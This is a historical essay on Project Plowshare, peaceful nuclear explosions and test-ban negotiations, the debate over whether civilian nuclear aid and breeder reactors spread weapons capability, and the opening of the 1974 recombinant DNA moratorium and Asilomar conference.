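The Commission had announced Plowshare in June 1958, but the suspension of testing stopped it four months later. During the pause, John McCone, who had succeeded Strauss, asked Eisenhower for permission to announce the first Plowshare explosion, Project Gnome, because the preparations would take a year. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records Eisenhower's worry that this "almost serves notice to the world" that America had given up on a ban. He agreed to the announcement, but wanted it to invite foreign observers and leave the final decision on the detonation to him.

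McCone's reasons had little to do with what Gnome would achieve. He thought the announcement might prod the Soviet negotiators, who he believed did not want an agreement anyway. A civilian project would also give work to bomb designers at the weapons laboratories, which McCone said were becoming hard to hold together without tests. He singled out Livermore, which had "considerable interest in Plowshare".

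The Soviet Union, not Plowshare, broke the moratorium by resuming weapons tests on 31 August 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. Plowshare's Gnome test took place in New Mexico that December, in front of several hundred spectators. It was meant to test whether a 3-kiloton explosion 361 metres underground could yield usable heat and radioactive isotopes for medicine. The engineers had designed the explosion to stay sealed underground, but within minutes a radioactive cloud came out of the shaft, and workers had to close the road and wash down cars.

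The Commission set off Sedan at its Nevada test site on 6 July 1962 to learn how well a nuclear device could dig. At 104 kilotons, it was far larger than Gnome. It threw out about 12 million tons of earth and left a crater nearly 400 metres wide and 100 metres deep, so the excavation was a success. But roughly 30% of the energy came from fission, which made Sedan much dirtier than the bombs Lawrence and Teller had described. The cloud drifted north-east and dropped fallout as far as South Dakota and Iowa.

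Sedan was a trial for projects like Chariot, the Alaskan harbour. The Inupiat village of Point Hope was 48 kilometres from the Chariot site at Cape Thompson, and its people hunted caribou on the land, but the Commission described the site as a barren wasteland far from any human habitation. The villagers knew what fallout had done to the Marshall Islanders near Bikini in 1954, so they set up a council and wrote to the Commission in protest. Biologists at the University of Alaska complained that the plans included no environmental study.

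The Commission then paid for 42 such studies, which confirmed that radioactive material passed from lichens to the caribou that ate them, and then to the villagers. Engineers had already replaced the original thermonuclear devices with smaller ones. The blast never took place, although nobody formally cancelled it. People who would have borne the risk had forced the Commission to measure it before any blast.

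### The 1963 ban and the Panama canal

In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. An earlier American draft had made an exception for peaceful explosions. The Soviets objected, and the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, gave up the exception in return for a clause that let countries withdraw from the treaty. The final text covered "any other nuclear explosion" as well as weapons tests. It allowed underground explosions only if they did not spread radioactive debris beyond the territory of the country responsible.

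This rule was a serious problem for digging. An explosion meant to free gas can stay sealed underground, but one that digs a canal must break the surface and always releases some debris. The signatories had not settled how much debris counted. According to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013), the Soviet Union thought the rule covered only radioactive particles, while the United States included gases. Yet the Atomic Energy Commission, while planning a canal, took the treaty to forbid only radioactivity above international safety standards.

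The first dispute arose in January 1965, when American aircraft and stations in the Far East detected debris from a Soviet explosion. Secretary of State Dean Rusk raised it with the Soviet ambassador, who denied six days later that any debris had crossed the border. Both governments had radioactive leaks to hide, and they eventually reached what a State Department document called a "gentleman's agreement" not to publicise them.

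Congress had meanwhile approved $17.5 million in September 1964 to study a new sea-level canal between the Atlantic and the Pacific. The planners looked at routes through Panama, Colombia, Costa Rica and Nicaragua. Pell reports that nuclear excavation on some of these routes might have required evacuating up to 30,000 people. The planners' fallout maps relied on wind forecasts that later tests cast doubt on. In 1965, a Plowshare test called Palanquin unexpectedly blew open a crater and released more radiation than predicted, and its cloud nearly reached Canada.

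The study commission concluded in 1970 that nobody should plan a canal on the assumption that nuclear excavation would be available. Panama also had objections, and new treaties that would have let the United States build a canal there were never ratified. The test ban's debris rule was one of several obstacles, but in this case the ban clearly hindered the promised civilian use.

### Gas that nobody could sell

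Plowshare could work entirely underground when it used explosions to extract natural gas. Some sandstone holds a great deal of gas but lets it flow very slowly. An explosion in such rock leaves a cavity, whose roof collapses into a tall chimney of rubble. Cracks spread outwards from the chimney, and gas can flow through them to a well. A 1967 study suggested that the technique could add at least 18 years to the nation's gas supply, at a fraction of the cost of other methods.

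The Commission and its industrial partners tried this three times. Gasbuggy, a 29-kiloton explosion in New Mexico in December 1967, stayed sealed as planned. Rulison, a 40-kiloton explosion in Colorado in September 1969, also stayed sealed, and the well produced nearly 6 million cubic metres of gas in a month, as much as the region normally produced in six years. In May 1973, Rio Blanco used three devices stacked in one Colorado well. The cavities were meant to connect but did not, and the top one contained no gas.

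The gas contained tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. Because methane is made of carbon and hydrogen, no filter could separate out the tritium. The companies could have diluted the gas with ordinary gas, but the Commission did not let them sell it. Investigators also found strontium-90 at Rio Blanco.

The danger to the public may have been small. The Commission's own assessment put the highest likely dose from burning off gas at Rio Blanco at less than 1% of what people receive each year from natural sources. But gas from a normal well gave households no extra dose, so they had little reason to accept even a small one. Private companies had paid most of the cost of Rulison and Rio Blanco and earned nothing from either.

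Some communities rejected projects before any explosion took place. In 1967 Columbia Gas proposed Project Ketch, a 24-kiloton explosion in a Pennsylvania state forest to create a storage chamber for gas. A local newspaper reported that the project, if successful, would employ two to four men. Opponents collected 4,600 signatures, and the company withdrew in 1968.

In 1976 a government energy official told a conference that nuclear fracturing of gas wells was "not commercially attractive" and that the public was "downright hostile". The government closed Plowshare in 1977, after 27 tests with 35 devices between 1961 and 1973. Poor economics and local opposition had ended it before President Carter's test-ban talks began.

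### The Soviet programme: a copy more than a race

The Soviet Union carried out about 120 peaceful explosions between 1965 and 1988, more than four times the American total. It used them to dig reservoirs, make storage chambers, stimulate oil and gas fields and map underground geology with shock waves. Some worked. In 1966 Soviet engineers used a 30-kiloton device in Uzbekistan to seal a gas well that had been burning for almost three years. Others leaked radioactive material, including one in Siberia in 1978 that contaminated the surrounding forest.

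Soviet officials made the promise before they had a programme. In 1949 Andrei Vyshinsky falsely told the United Nations that his country was already using atomic energy to level mountains. The first Soviet civilian explosion, whose debris Rusk complained about, came in January 1965. At Chagan, in Kazakhstan, engineers set off about 140 kilotons beside a river to make a reservoir. The method and crater size were very similar to Sedan's.

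The similarity suggests imitation, but the timing does not suggest a race. The first Soviet explosion came more than three years after Gnome. The American programme shrank while the Soviet one grew, and specialists from the two countries began meeting in 1969 to exchange results. McCone told Eisenhower that the Canadians had a project ready for the Athabasca tar sands but were holding back because they "do not wish to be the first to fire a device".

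Being first offered little advantage. If one country learned to dig harbours with bombs, the other could dig its own a few years later, and neither stood to lose a large market. Success would have brought some prestige, but both countries spent far less on civilian explosions than on weapons or space.

The Soviet programme lasted longer because its managers did not have to find a buyer for the gas or win over a village council. Mikhail Gorbachev suspended Soviet nuclear testing, including peaceful explosions, for 19 months from August 1985. A few more peaceful explosions followed before the government closed the programme in 1989. Johnson (2009) writes in *Unfinished Business*, her history of the test ban, that both countries gave up amid environmental concerns and with few if any economic benefits.

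### Article V and India's test

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned the promise into something close to a legal entitlement. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them or any "other nuclear explosive devices", which ruled out peaceful ones too. In return, Article V said that the benefits of peaceful explosions should be available to them without discrimination, at the lowest possible price and with no charge for research. No country ever had a harbour or a gas well blasted under Article V. Johnson explains that the United States and the Soviet Union added the article because other countries feared missing out on advanced technology.

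India refused to sign the treaty, which it considered discriminatory, and so kept its right to explode a nuclear device. It exploded one on 18 May 1974, about 100 metres beneath the desert at Pokharan in Rajasthan. The government announced a yield of 12 kilotons, though some outside estimates were lower. It called this a peaceful nuclear explosion experiment and spoke of uses in mining and earth-moving.

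The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor near Bombay that Canada had supplied in the 1950s. The United States had provided the reactor with heavy water, which slows neutrons enough to keep the chain reaction going. India separated the plutonium from the spent fuel in its own plant. It had promised both countries to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but the agreements did not mention explosions, and India argued that a peaceful explosion was a peaceful purpose. Canada had told India in 1971 that it did not accept this reading, and it suspended its nuclear assistance after the test.

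India's argument was weak, but American physicists had been making a similar one since 1957. If Sedan was civil engineering, it was hard to explain why a smaller Indian explosion was a weapon. The promise of peaceful explosions probably did not cause India's test, because India had strong military and political motives. China had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested its first bomb in 1964. But the promise let India demonstrate a bomb without admitting that it had one, which reduced the diplomatic damage. No civilian project followed, and Raja Ramanna, who had directed the work, said in 1997 that the device had been a bomb.

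### The threshold treaties and the talks of 1977 to 1980

Less than seven weeks after India's test, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a treaty that limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. It did not cover peaceful explosions, so either side could have tested a bigger warhead and called it excavation. A second treaty closed this loophole in 1976 by applying the same limit to individual peaceful explosions.

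The limit restrained very little, as 150 kilotons was about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. But the 1976 treaty also provided for data exchanges and, after years of Soviet resistance to intrusive inspection, for foreign inspectors at some larger projects. The Soviet negotiator Roland Timerbaev later wrote that the treaty may have laid some of the groundwork for verification in later agreements. Peaceful explosions may have helped the cause of a test ban in this one respect, even though the Soviet Union never set off one large enough to require an inspection.

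When talks on a complete test ban resumed in October 1977, the United States and the Soviet Union had swapped positions. Soviet negotiators now wanted to exempt peaceful explosions, and the Americans, who had just closed Plowshare, wanted to ban them. *The Test Ban Challenge* (Burr, 2010) quotes the American argument that an exemption would encourage other countries "to emulate the Indian example".

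The disagreement eased quickly. By early November Brezhnev had offered to suspend peaceful explosions for the length of a three-year treaty. In September 1978 American officials still listed the subject as unresolved, but reported that the Soviet side was moving towards their position.

By then the opposition in Washington was a bigger problem. The weapons laboratories and the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that they needed tests to be sure ageing warheads still worked, and that the Soviet Union might cheat with small explosions. Carter cut the treaty's proposed length from indefinite to five years and then to three, and agreed to allow very small nuclear experiments. Johnson writes that these compromises disappointed almost everyone. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 then ruined what was left of the talks.

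### China's exemption, 1996

The last attempt to save peaceful nuclear explosions came during negotiations for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which began in Geneva in 1994. China wanted the treaty to exempt them. Its ambassador, Sha Zukang, argued that a populous developing country short of energy and minerals "cannot abandon forever any promising and potentially useful technology". This was a cost-of-delay argument in its broadest form, since Sha could point only to benefits that might appear later.

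Most delegates at first assumed that China would trade the demand for something it cared about more. They became less sure as China kept putting effort and prestige behind it. India complicated matters by proposing that the exemption cover any country that had already conducted a peaceful explosion, which would have included India. Pakistan, though friendly with China, opposed any exemption.

In February 1996 Iran suggested a compromise under which countries could apply to conduct a peaceful explosion, and it would go ahead if four-fifths of the treaty's members agreed. Several governments liked the idea because they expected no application ever to succeed. Campaigners pointed out that an applicant would have to show that its explosion brought no military benefit, which would give weapons laboratories a reason to employ teams of bomb designers for years to work on the problem. The governments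 that had liked the idea then turned against it.

On 6 June Sha announced that China could accept a temporary ban on peaceful explosions. Two days later China tested a nuclear weapon. Canada's ambassador objected to any mention of peaceful explosions in the treaty, because it would give the idea new recognition "despite 30 years of experience" (Conference on Disarmament, *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Thirty-Eighth Plenary Meeting*, 1996). Canada, whose reactor had made India's plutonium, then worked out a text that China could accept, which was added to the draft treaty on 28 June.

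The *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1996) bans every nuclear explosion. The compromise is a few sentences in Article VIII, which covers reviews of how the treaty works. They let any member ask a review conference to consider allowing underground explosions for peaceful purposes. The conference would have to agree by consensus and then recommend an amendment that rules out any military benefit, and a single vote against the amendment would defeat it. The first review is due ten years after the treaty enters into force, which it has not yet done. China could say that peaceful explosions might still be allowed, while everyone else could be confident that they would not be.

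### How much delay the promise caused

Nearly 38 years passed between the opening of test-ban talks in October 1958 and the signing of the comprehensive treaty in September 1996. Disputes over peaceful explosions account for very little of that time. In 1963 the Americans traded away their exception. In 1977 the Soviet Union made its main concession about a month after formal talks began. China's demand occupied delegates for much of early 1996, but they finished the treaty that year, as planned.

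Disputes over verification lasted far longer. Seismologists could detect large underground explosions, but small ones were harder to tell from earthquakes, and the Soviet Union did not want foreign inspectors on its territory. Teller and other weapons scientists made the problem look worse by publishing ways to hide a test. The dispute was the main reason the 1963 treaty did not ban underground testing, and opponents of a ban raised it again in the late 1970s.

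The weapons laboratories' wish to keep testing is harder to separate from the promise, because the same people often made both arguments. A memorandum of July 1958, published by the Office of the Historian (1958), proposed a ban on fallout that would have let the laboratories go on testing tactical weapons, clean weapons and missile warheads. The clean bomb was the easiest of these to defend in public, and in 1957 it had given a president who was leaning towards a ban a humane reason to wait.

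But the laboratories did not need the civilian promise to oppose a test ban. They fought Carter's treaty in 1978, a year after Plowshare had closed, and their arguments about ageing warheads and Soviet cheating worked at least as well as the clean bomb had. Their opposition continued after the promise collapsed, which suggests that the desire to keep improving and checking weapons drove it all along.

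## Civilian nuclear aid and breeder reactors, 1955 to the 1990s: did the promise spread weapons capability?

American companies saw little profit in nuclear power in the mid-1950s, but their government was already helping other countries acquire reactors. It signed the first agreement, with Turkey, in June 1955, and dozens followed. A typical recipient got a small research reactor, uranium to run it and training for its scientists. In exchange, it promised to use this aid only for peaceful purposes and to let inspectors check.

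The trade was risky because power stations and bombs use related materials. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, in which the share of the isotope uranium-235 has been raised from the natural 0.7% to about 90%. Most power reactors need only a few per cent, but a plant that enriches uranium for them can enrich it further for a bomb. Plutonium forms in any reactor that runs on uranium, but it stays in the intensely radioactive spent fuel until a chemical plant separates it, a step called reprocessing. A country with a power reactor but neither kind of plant is therefore still some way from a bomb.

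### Reactors in exchange for inspections

The inspections, known as safeguards, work much like an audit. A reactor's operator records how much nuclear material arrives, how much leaves and where the rest is. Inspectors compare these records with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to check whether anyone has moved fuel between visits. They can report missing material, but they can't stop a government from taking it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, gradually took over this work from the supplier countries.

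Early safeguards usually covered only what a supplier had delivered, so a country could build its own plant and keep inspectors out of it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 closed this gap for members without nuclear weapons by requiring them to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Part of what they got in return was Article IV, which recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits all members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information.

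The article doesn't define where a peaceful programme ends. Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risk, points out in Asterisk magazine that the treaty leaves wide leeway for national enrichment and reprocessing plants. A member can come within "a screw's turn" of a weapon without breaking its obligations.

Before 1974, suppliers worried little that civilian nuclear aid could spread weapons capability. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann explains in his doctoral dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* (2008), that a country could buy reprocessing equipment quite easily because people widely believed that only civilian programmes would use it. India built its first reprocessing plant between 1958 and 1964 with chemical equipment from the United States and Europe, and with American training. The expectation of civilian use had left suppliers without a rule restricting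 such sales, and India's 1974 nuclear test showed that these sales could help a country develop weapons.

### How suppliers competed for customers

At first the United States had few serious competitors outside the Soviet bloc, and it used this position to attach conditions to its nuclear exports. A 1957 National Security Council report argued that American leadership in these exports would help win acceptance for safeguards. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, describes how this worked in Sweden. In the late 1940s Swedish officials had planned a power programme that would produce plutonium for bombs as a by-product. But the United States kept the price of enriched uranium low and required buyers to accept American inspections, and by 1963 Sweden's engineers had concluded that reactors using this fuel were more economical than their own design.

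By the 1970s West Germany, France and Canada were also selling reactors, and a buyer who disliked one supplier's terms could try another. In 1974 the United States stopped taking new orders for enriched uranium because its plants were fully booked, which made it look like an unreliable supplier. The next year West Germany agreed to sell Brazil up to eight reactors together with enrichment and reprocessing technology. The American firm Westinghouse was already building Brazil's first power reactor, but the US government would not let it offer enrichment or reprocessing plants. Including this technology helped make the German offer more attractive, but the technology could also be used to produce material for weapons.

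Miller lists similar proposed exports of enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. Each buyer publicly justified the deal by its need for nuclear energy. In every case, American pressure stopped at least part of the sale or led to tighter safeguards.

India's test also led supplier countries to coordinate their export rules. In 1974 they issued a "trigger list" of items that could be exported only under safeguards, and a group that became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group began to set common guidelines. The hardest condition to agree on was safeguards at all of a buyer's nuclear facilities, including those it had built itself. The United States made this a condition of its exports in 1978, but the group did not adopt the same rule until 1992. In the meantime, strict sellers lost business. In 1979, for example, Argentina chose a West German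 reactor over a cheaper Canadian one, partly because Canada insisted on safeguards at all of Argentina's nuclear facilities.

The wider evidence suggests that foreign policy drove the loosening more than profit did. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, analysed more than 2,000 agreements and found that suppliers mainly used nuclear aid for strategic ends, helping allies and countries that shared an enemy with them. In his dissertation he also tested whether new suppliers behaved differently from established ones, as they might if they were cutting standards to enter the market, and found no significant support for this. But some deals did have a commercial motive. France, Italy and Brazil all had Iraqi oil in mind when they helped Iraq.

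In Article IV, suppliers promised to share the benefits of civilian nuclear technology with every country that gave up the bomb. The same research raises doubts about whether they kept that promise. Countries that joined the treaty were statistically less likely to receive civilian nuclear aid than those that stayed out, and in practice suppliers shared the technology with friendly countries.

### Did civilian aid lead to weapons programmes?

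Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, argued that peaceful nuclear aid, even aid that looks harmless, such as training scientists, makes countries more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they face a security threat. Engineers who have learned to handle radioactive material can use the skill in a civilian or a weapons programme, and leaders may be tempted to explore building a bomb once they have the means.

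His dissertation describes the method, which follows each country from 1950 to 2000 and keeps a running count of the nuclear cooperation agreements it has received. A statistical model estimates how this count changes the chance that a country with no weapons programme starts one at a given moment (the "hazard"). The model allows for income, industry, military rivals, recent conflicts, alliances and type of government.

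In Fuhrmann's analysis, each additional civilian nuclear agreement was associated with an 11% higher hazard of starting a weapons programme and a 12% higher hazard of acquiring a bomb. Argentina had received 15 agreements by 1968 and 23 by 1978, the year one of Fuhrmann's sources gives for the start of its weapons programme. Fuhrmann multiplies 11% by the eight extra agreements to get an 88% increase in the hazard of starting a programme, but the effects compound in this kind of model, so the figure should be closer to 130%. Other factors had much larger effects. Having a military rival raised the hazard by 868%, and crossing a threshold of industrial development raised it by 325%.

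The influence could also run the other way. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to sign civilian agreements, and Fuhrmann found that countries pursuing weapons were more likely to receive aid. He tried to separate the two effects by estimating them together, using factors such as energy demand and the price of oil to help predict a country's number of agreements, and still found a link between agreements and weapons decisions. But this method works only if those factors affect weapons decisions solely through the agreements, and an oil shock can also change how threatened a country feels or how much it can spend on its army.

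Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), in *Correspondence*, replied to Fuhrmann's article in the same journal. Matthew Kroenig had already found that what he called sensitive assistance made countries more likely to acquire weapons, and that ordinary civilian aid did not. Sensitive assistance meant help with bomb design, weapons-grade material, or enrichment and reprocessing plants. If he is right, the danger comes from a short list of exports that suppliers could refuse while still selling reactors.

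Miller objected to counting agreements. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never started building a power reactor. Miller counted reactors instead. The table uses his figures for 1954 to 2000, in which each country is counted once per year. The numbers of new weapons programmes are calculated from the rates he reports.

| Situation that year | Country-years | New weapons programmes | Annual rate |
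|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| None operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |
| None operating or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |

Countries with a working reactor started weapons programmes slightly less often than countries without one. If reactors under construction are included, the rate is more than twice as high as elsewhere, but this comparison rests on four cases, including Iran, where work on the only power reactor had stopped when the weapons programme began. Most of the difference disappeared once Miller controlled for income and industry. In seven of his nine models, countries with nuclear energy were less likely to seek a bomb, though none of the results was statistically distinguishable from zero.

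He offers two reasons why energy programmes might hold countries back from building weapons. The first is that they attract attention. American intelligence underestimated the weapons programmes of countries with power reactors in about 15% of its assessments, against 52% for countries without them. The assessments were not much more accurate overall, because analysts overestimated the weapons programmes of countries with reactors far more often. Countries with reactors were also more than three times as likely to face American sanctions in a given year.

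The other reason is dependence on foreign fuel. In 1977 Taiwanese officials met to discuss American demands to limit their nuclear work. Most said they had to accept, because nuclear plants would soon supply half of the island's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea faced similar threats from the United States and Canada. Both countries gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s, although they also feared losing American military protection.

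Neither study can settle the question of cause. Both rest on about fifteen weapons programmes at most, so reclassifying one or two countries can change the result, and researchers cannot assign reactors at random. Miller's finding of no clear effect is also compatible with a moderate effect in either direction. Even if the true effect is close to zero, that would be the net result of technical help towards a bomb and political pressure against one. A contributor to an ISSF review of Miller's later book on sanctions notes that leaders who expect punishment may never start a programme, so the cases where the threat worked best are hard to observe.

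The two findings may also both be true, because Fuhrmann's agreements include research reactors and training, while Miller leaves research reactors out. A research reactor supplied by Canada produced the plutonium for India's test. Small-scale aid may have spread the skills needed for a bomb, while large power programmes made countries too dependent on foreign suppliers to use those skills.

Civilian aid clearly spread capability, even if it seldom led to weapons. Miller cites data showing that 21 countries built enrichment or reprocessing facilities without ever acquiring a bomb, and 15 of those had nuclear energy programmes. Reprocessing is harder to justify than enrichment for a country with a few ordinary reactors, because buying fresh uranium is cheaper. Its main civilian justification was to fuel breeder reactors, which most of these countries did not yet have.

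### Why the breeder looked necessary

A breeder reactor makes more fuel than it burns. An ordinary reactor gets most of its energy from uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which does not sustain a chain reaction but turns into plutonium when it absorbs a neutron. Plutonium is a good reactor fuel, so a reactor that converted uranium-238 fast enough could in principle get dozens of times more energy from each tonne of ore.

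This depends on having spare neutrons. In round numbers, destroying 100 plutonium atoms with fast neutrons releases about 240 new neutrons. The reactor needs 100 of these to destroy the next 100 atoms and keep the reaction going. If the steel, coolant and other materials absorb 25, the remaining 115 can turn uranium-238 into plutonium, so the reactor makes 115 plutonium atoms for the 100 it used. Slow neutrons give a smaller surplus because plutonium more often absorbs them without splitting.

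Water slows neutrons down, so breeder designers usually cool the core with liquid sodium, which burns in air and reacts violently with water. The necessary precautions make breeders expensive to build. Breeders also need reprocessing plants to supply their first load of plutonium and to recover the plutonium they produce. The first load for a large breeder is several tonnes, and less than ten kilograms is enough for a bomb.

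A breeder therefore makes economic sense only if uranium is very expensive. Suppose a breeder costs $500 million more than an ordinary 1,000-megawatt reactor, and financing the difference costs 10%, or $50 million, a year. The ordinary reactor uses about 200 tonnes of natural uranium a year. Leaving aside enrichment and reprocessing costs, the breeder breaks even only if uranium costs at least $250 a kilogram. In the early 1990s the price was around $25.

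Around 1970, forecasters expected uranium to become scarce. American electricity use had been doubling about every ten years, utilities were ordering dozens of reactors, and geologists knew of only limited deposits of cheap ore. The Atomic Energy Commission expected the United States to have about a million megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, or about 1,000 large reactors. In 1971, President Nixon called the breeder "our best hope today" for clean and economical energy and set 1980 as the date for a working demonstration plant. Rival programs in the Soviet Union, France and Britain all started up prototypes of 150 to 250 megawatts between 1972 and 1974.

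Uranium rose from about $7 a pound in 1973 to more than $40 in the late 1970s, which seemed to confirm the forecast. But the higher price encouraged mining companies to explore, and they found large new deposits in Canada and Australia. Growth in electricity demand slowed, and utilities cancelled reactors. In 2000 uranium was cheap, and the United States had just under 100,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity, a tenth of what the Commission had expected.

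The forecasts were defensible because they extended trends that had held for decades. But they came largely from agencies that wanted to build breeders, and a programme that needed twenty years to deliver had to start before anyone could check them. The promise of an almost inexhaustible fuel, together with the fear of depending on foreign energy after the 1973 oil embargo, explains the haste much better than military demand, which explains little of it. The nuclear powers already had other ways of making bomb plutonium, and West Germany and Japan were not building bombs.

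### Carter's decision to slow down alone

On 7 April 1977 President Carter announced that the United States would indefinitely defer the commercial reprocessing of spent fuel and put off commercial breeders. President Ford had already suspended the move towards reprocessing six months earlier. Carter hoped to show that a country with a large nuclear industry could do without plutonium, which would make it easier to ask other countries to do the same. A study group sponsored by the Ford Foundation had also advised that year that waiting would cost little, because uranium would last longer than the official forecasts implied.

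The decision put Carter in conflict with Congress over the Clinch River breeder, a demonstration plant of about 350 megawatts planned for Tennessee. He tried to cancel it, but Congress voted to keep it. In November 1977 he vetoed a bill that authorised money for the plant, the first veto of his presidency. He could delay the plant's licence, but Congress continued to fund the project. Its supporters cited the oil crisis and other countries' lead, and the contracts brought work to many states.

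Fear of spreading weapons had slowed the Clinch River breeder reactor, but the project ended because of its cost. President Reagan lifted the ban on commercial reprocessing in 1981 and backed the reactor, but no American company offered to reprocess fuel. The reactor's estimated cost had risen from about $700 million in 1972 to about $4 billion. The utilities had capped their contribution at roughly $250 million, so taxpayers would have to pay for nearly all the increase. In October 1983, opponents of nuclear power and conservatives who wanted to cut spending joined in a 56 to 40 Senate vote against further money. By then the government and its partners had spent more than $1.5 billion on the reactor, which was never built.

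Other countries did not follow Carter. France and Japan had little fuel of their own and saw plutonium as a way to avoid depending on imports. West Germany required utilities to show how they would deal with spent fuel before they could get licenses for new reactors, and reprocessing was the accepted method. Britain wanted to sell reprocessing to foreign customers, above all Japan. Many Europeans also suspected that the United States, which had plenty of uranium and coal, was asking them to give up an advantage it did not need.

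Japan was the first hard test. Its new reprocessing plant at Tokai was ready to start, but the spent fuel had come from the United States, so Japan needed American consent. In September 1977, after several months of negotiation, the United States let the plant run for two years with a limit on how much fuel it could process. Carter could have withheld consent, but that would have caused a serious breach with an ally.

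He also proposed the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, a study that ran from October 1977 to February 1980 and involved experts from more than forty countries. American officials hoped it would find a way to produce nuclear power without material usable in bombs. The experts concluded that no technical change alone could do this, and that the risks depended on each country's circumstances as well as its technology. They recommended better safeguards but accepted that breeders might suit countries with large nuclear programmes, so governments that wanted to continue could read this as permission.

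Carter's restraint may have worked better on countries that did not yet have reprocessing plants. The United States would have had difficulty convincing South Korea or Taiwan that reprocessing was unnecessary while building its own plutonium industry. France and West Germany also stopped offering reprocessing plants to new customers. But France announced this in December 1976, before Carter took office, and threats to cut off fuel and military protection did more than the American example to persuade South Korea and Taiwan.

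The United States lost very little by slowing its breeder program while other countries continued theirs, because the breeder never became competitive and those countries gained no market from being first. If uranium had run short as predicted, American utilities might have had to buy the technology from France.

### The bill and the plutonium

The International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of nuclear experts, estimated in 2010 that OECD countries had spent about $50 billion on breeder reactors, in 2007 dollars. West Germany finished a breeder at Kalkar in 1985 at a cost of about 7 billion marks, never loaded it with fuel and abandoned it in 1991. France's Superphénix, the largest breeder ever built, ran only intermittently between 1986 and 1996, and the national audit court put its total cost at about 60 billion francs. Britain closed its prototype in 1994. Japan's Monju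 reactor leaked sodium and caught fire in December 1995, within months of first supplying electricity, and hardly ran again.

The reprocessing plants kept running after the breeders had failed. Utilities had signed long-term contracts, governments had paid for the buildings, and in Japan the nuclear industry had become powerful enough to block a change in policy. France mixed much of its plutonium into fuel for ordinary reactors, although this cost more than using fresh uranium, while Britain mostly stored its plutonium.

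When Britain stopped reprocessing in 2022, it held about 140 tonnes of civilian plutonium, including some that belonged to foreign customers. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb, so the store could in principle supply about 17,500 bombs. Japan owned about 45 tonnes, nearly half of it in the British store and most of the rest in France. Nobody is known to have made a weapon from any of this plutonium, but it needs guards and inspectors while it is stored. In January 2025 the British government decided to turn its plutonium into solid waste for burial.

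## Recombinant DNA, 1973 to 1982: a moratorium, then a race for insulin

The Atomic Energy Commission let companies start building reactors before the safety questions were settled. In 1974, molecular biologists using a new technique called gene splicing instead put off some of their own experiments before anyone had come to harm and before the technique had produced anything to sell. Within three years, leading laboratories were racing to copy the gene for insulin, and by 1982 American officials had dropped most of the special rules for gene splicing.

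Gene splicing joins DNA from different organisms to make recombinant DNA. Enzymes cut a gene out of a rat's DNA, for example, and attach it to a vector, usually a small ring of DNA that can copy itself inside a bacterium. When the bacterium divides, it copies the rat gene too, which biologists call cloning the gene. Under the right conditions, it also makes the protein the gene encodes. Bacteria are cheap to grow in large tanks, so bacteria carrying the gene for a human hormone might become a source of that hormone. Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanley Cohen of Stanford published the first experiments of this kind in 1973, using bacterial genes.

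The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, a species that lives in the human gut. Biologists feared that a laboratory strain carrying a gene from a tumour virus or for a toxin might escape and spread among people. Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, traces the worry to 1971, when a Stanford graduate student described her supervisor Paul Berg's plan to put DNA from a monkey virus into bacteria. One of her instructors telephoned Berg to talk him out of it, and Berg dropped the experiment. At a conference in June 1973, about 140 biologists heard how easy splicing had become. Maxine Singer, who co-chaired the meeting, recalled in Time's *Doomsday*, "Here was someone talking about putting any two kinds of DNA together." The biologists asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks.

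### The moratorium and Asilomar

The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered a small group that included James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. In July 1974 they published an open letter in *Science*, asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as those with tumour viruses, until an international meeting could assess the hazards. They conceded that they had little evidence of danger and that some worthwhile research would suffer. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium.

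Researchers gave up fairly little by observing the moratorium. It lasted about seven months and covered a narrow set of experiments that few laboratories could do and that no company depended on for income. The people most likely to be first had also signed the letter, so anyone who complied had less reason to fear that a rival would carry on.

In February 1975 about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre on the California coast. They voted to replace the moratorium with rules that matched precautions to the suspected danger, and to keep deferring the riskiest work. Medical benefits played only a small part in the case for going ahead. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* acknowledged that there had "as yet been no practical application" of the technique. It expected useful applications, but mainly promised a better understanding of how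 cells work.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American biomedical research, turned the Asilomar principles into detailed guidelines and issued them in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory security, from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, a sealed laboratory built for the deadliest germs. They also required weakened bacteria for many experiments, and the NIH director had to certify a vector before anyone could use it. The rules covered only NIH-funded scientists, though other federal agencies soon adopted them.

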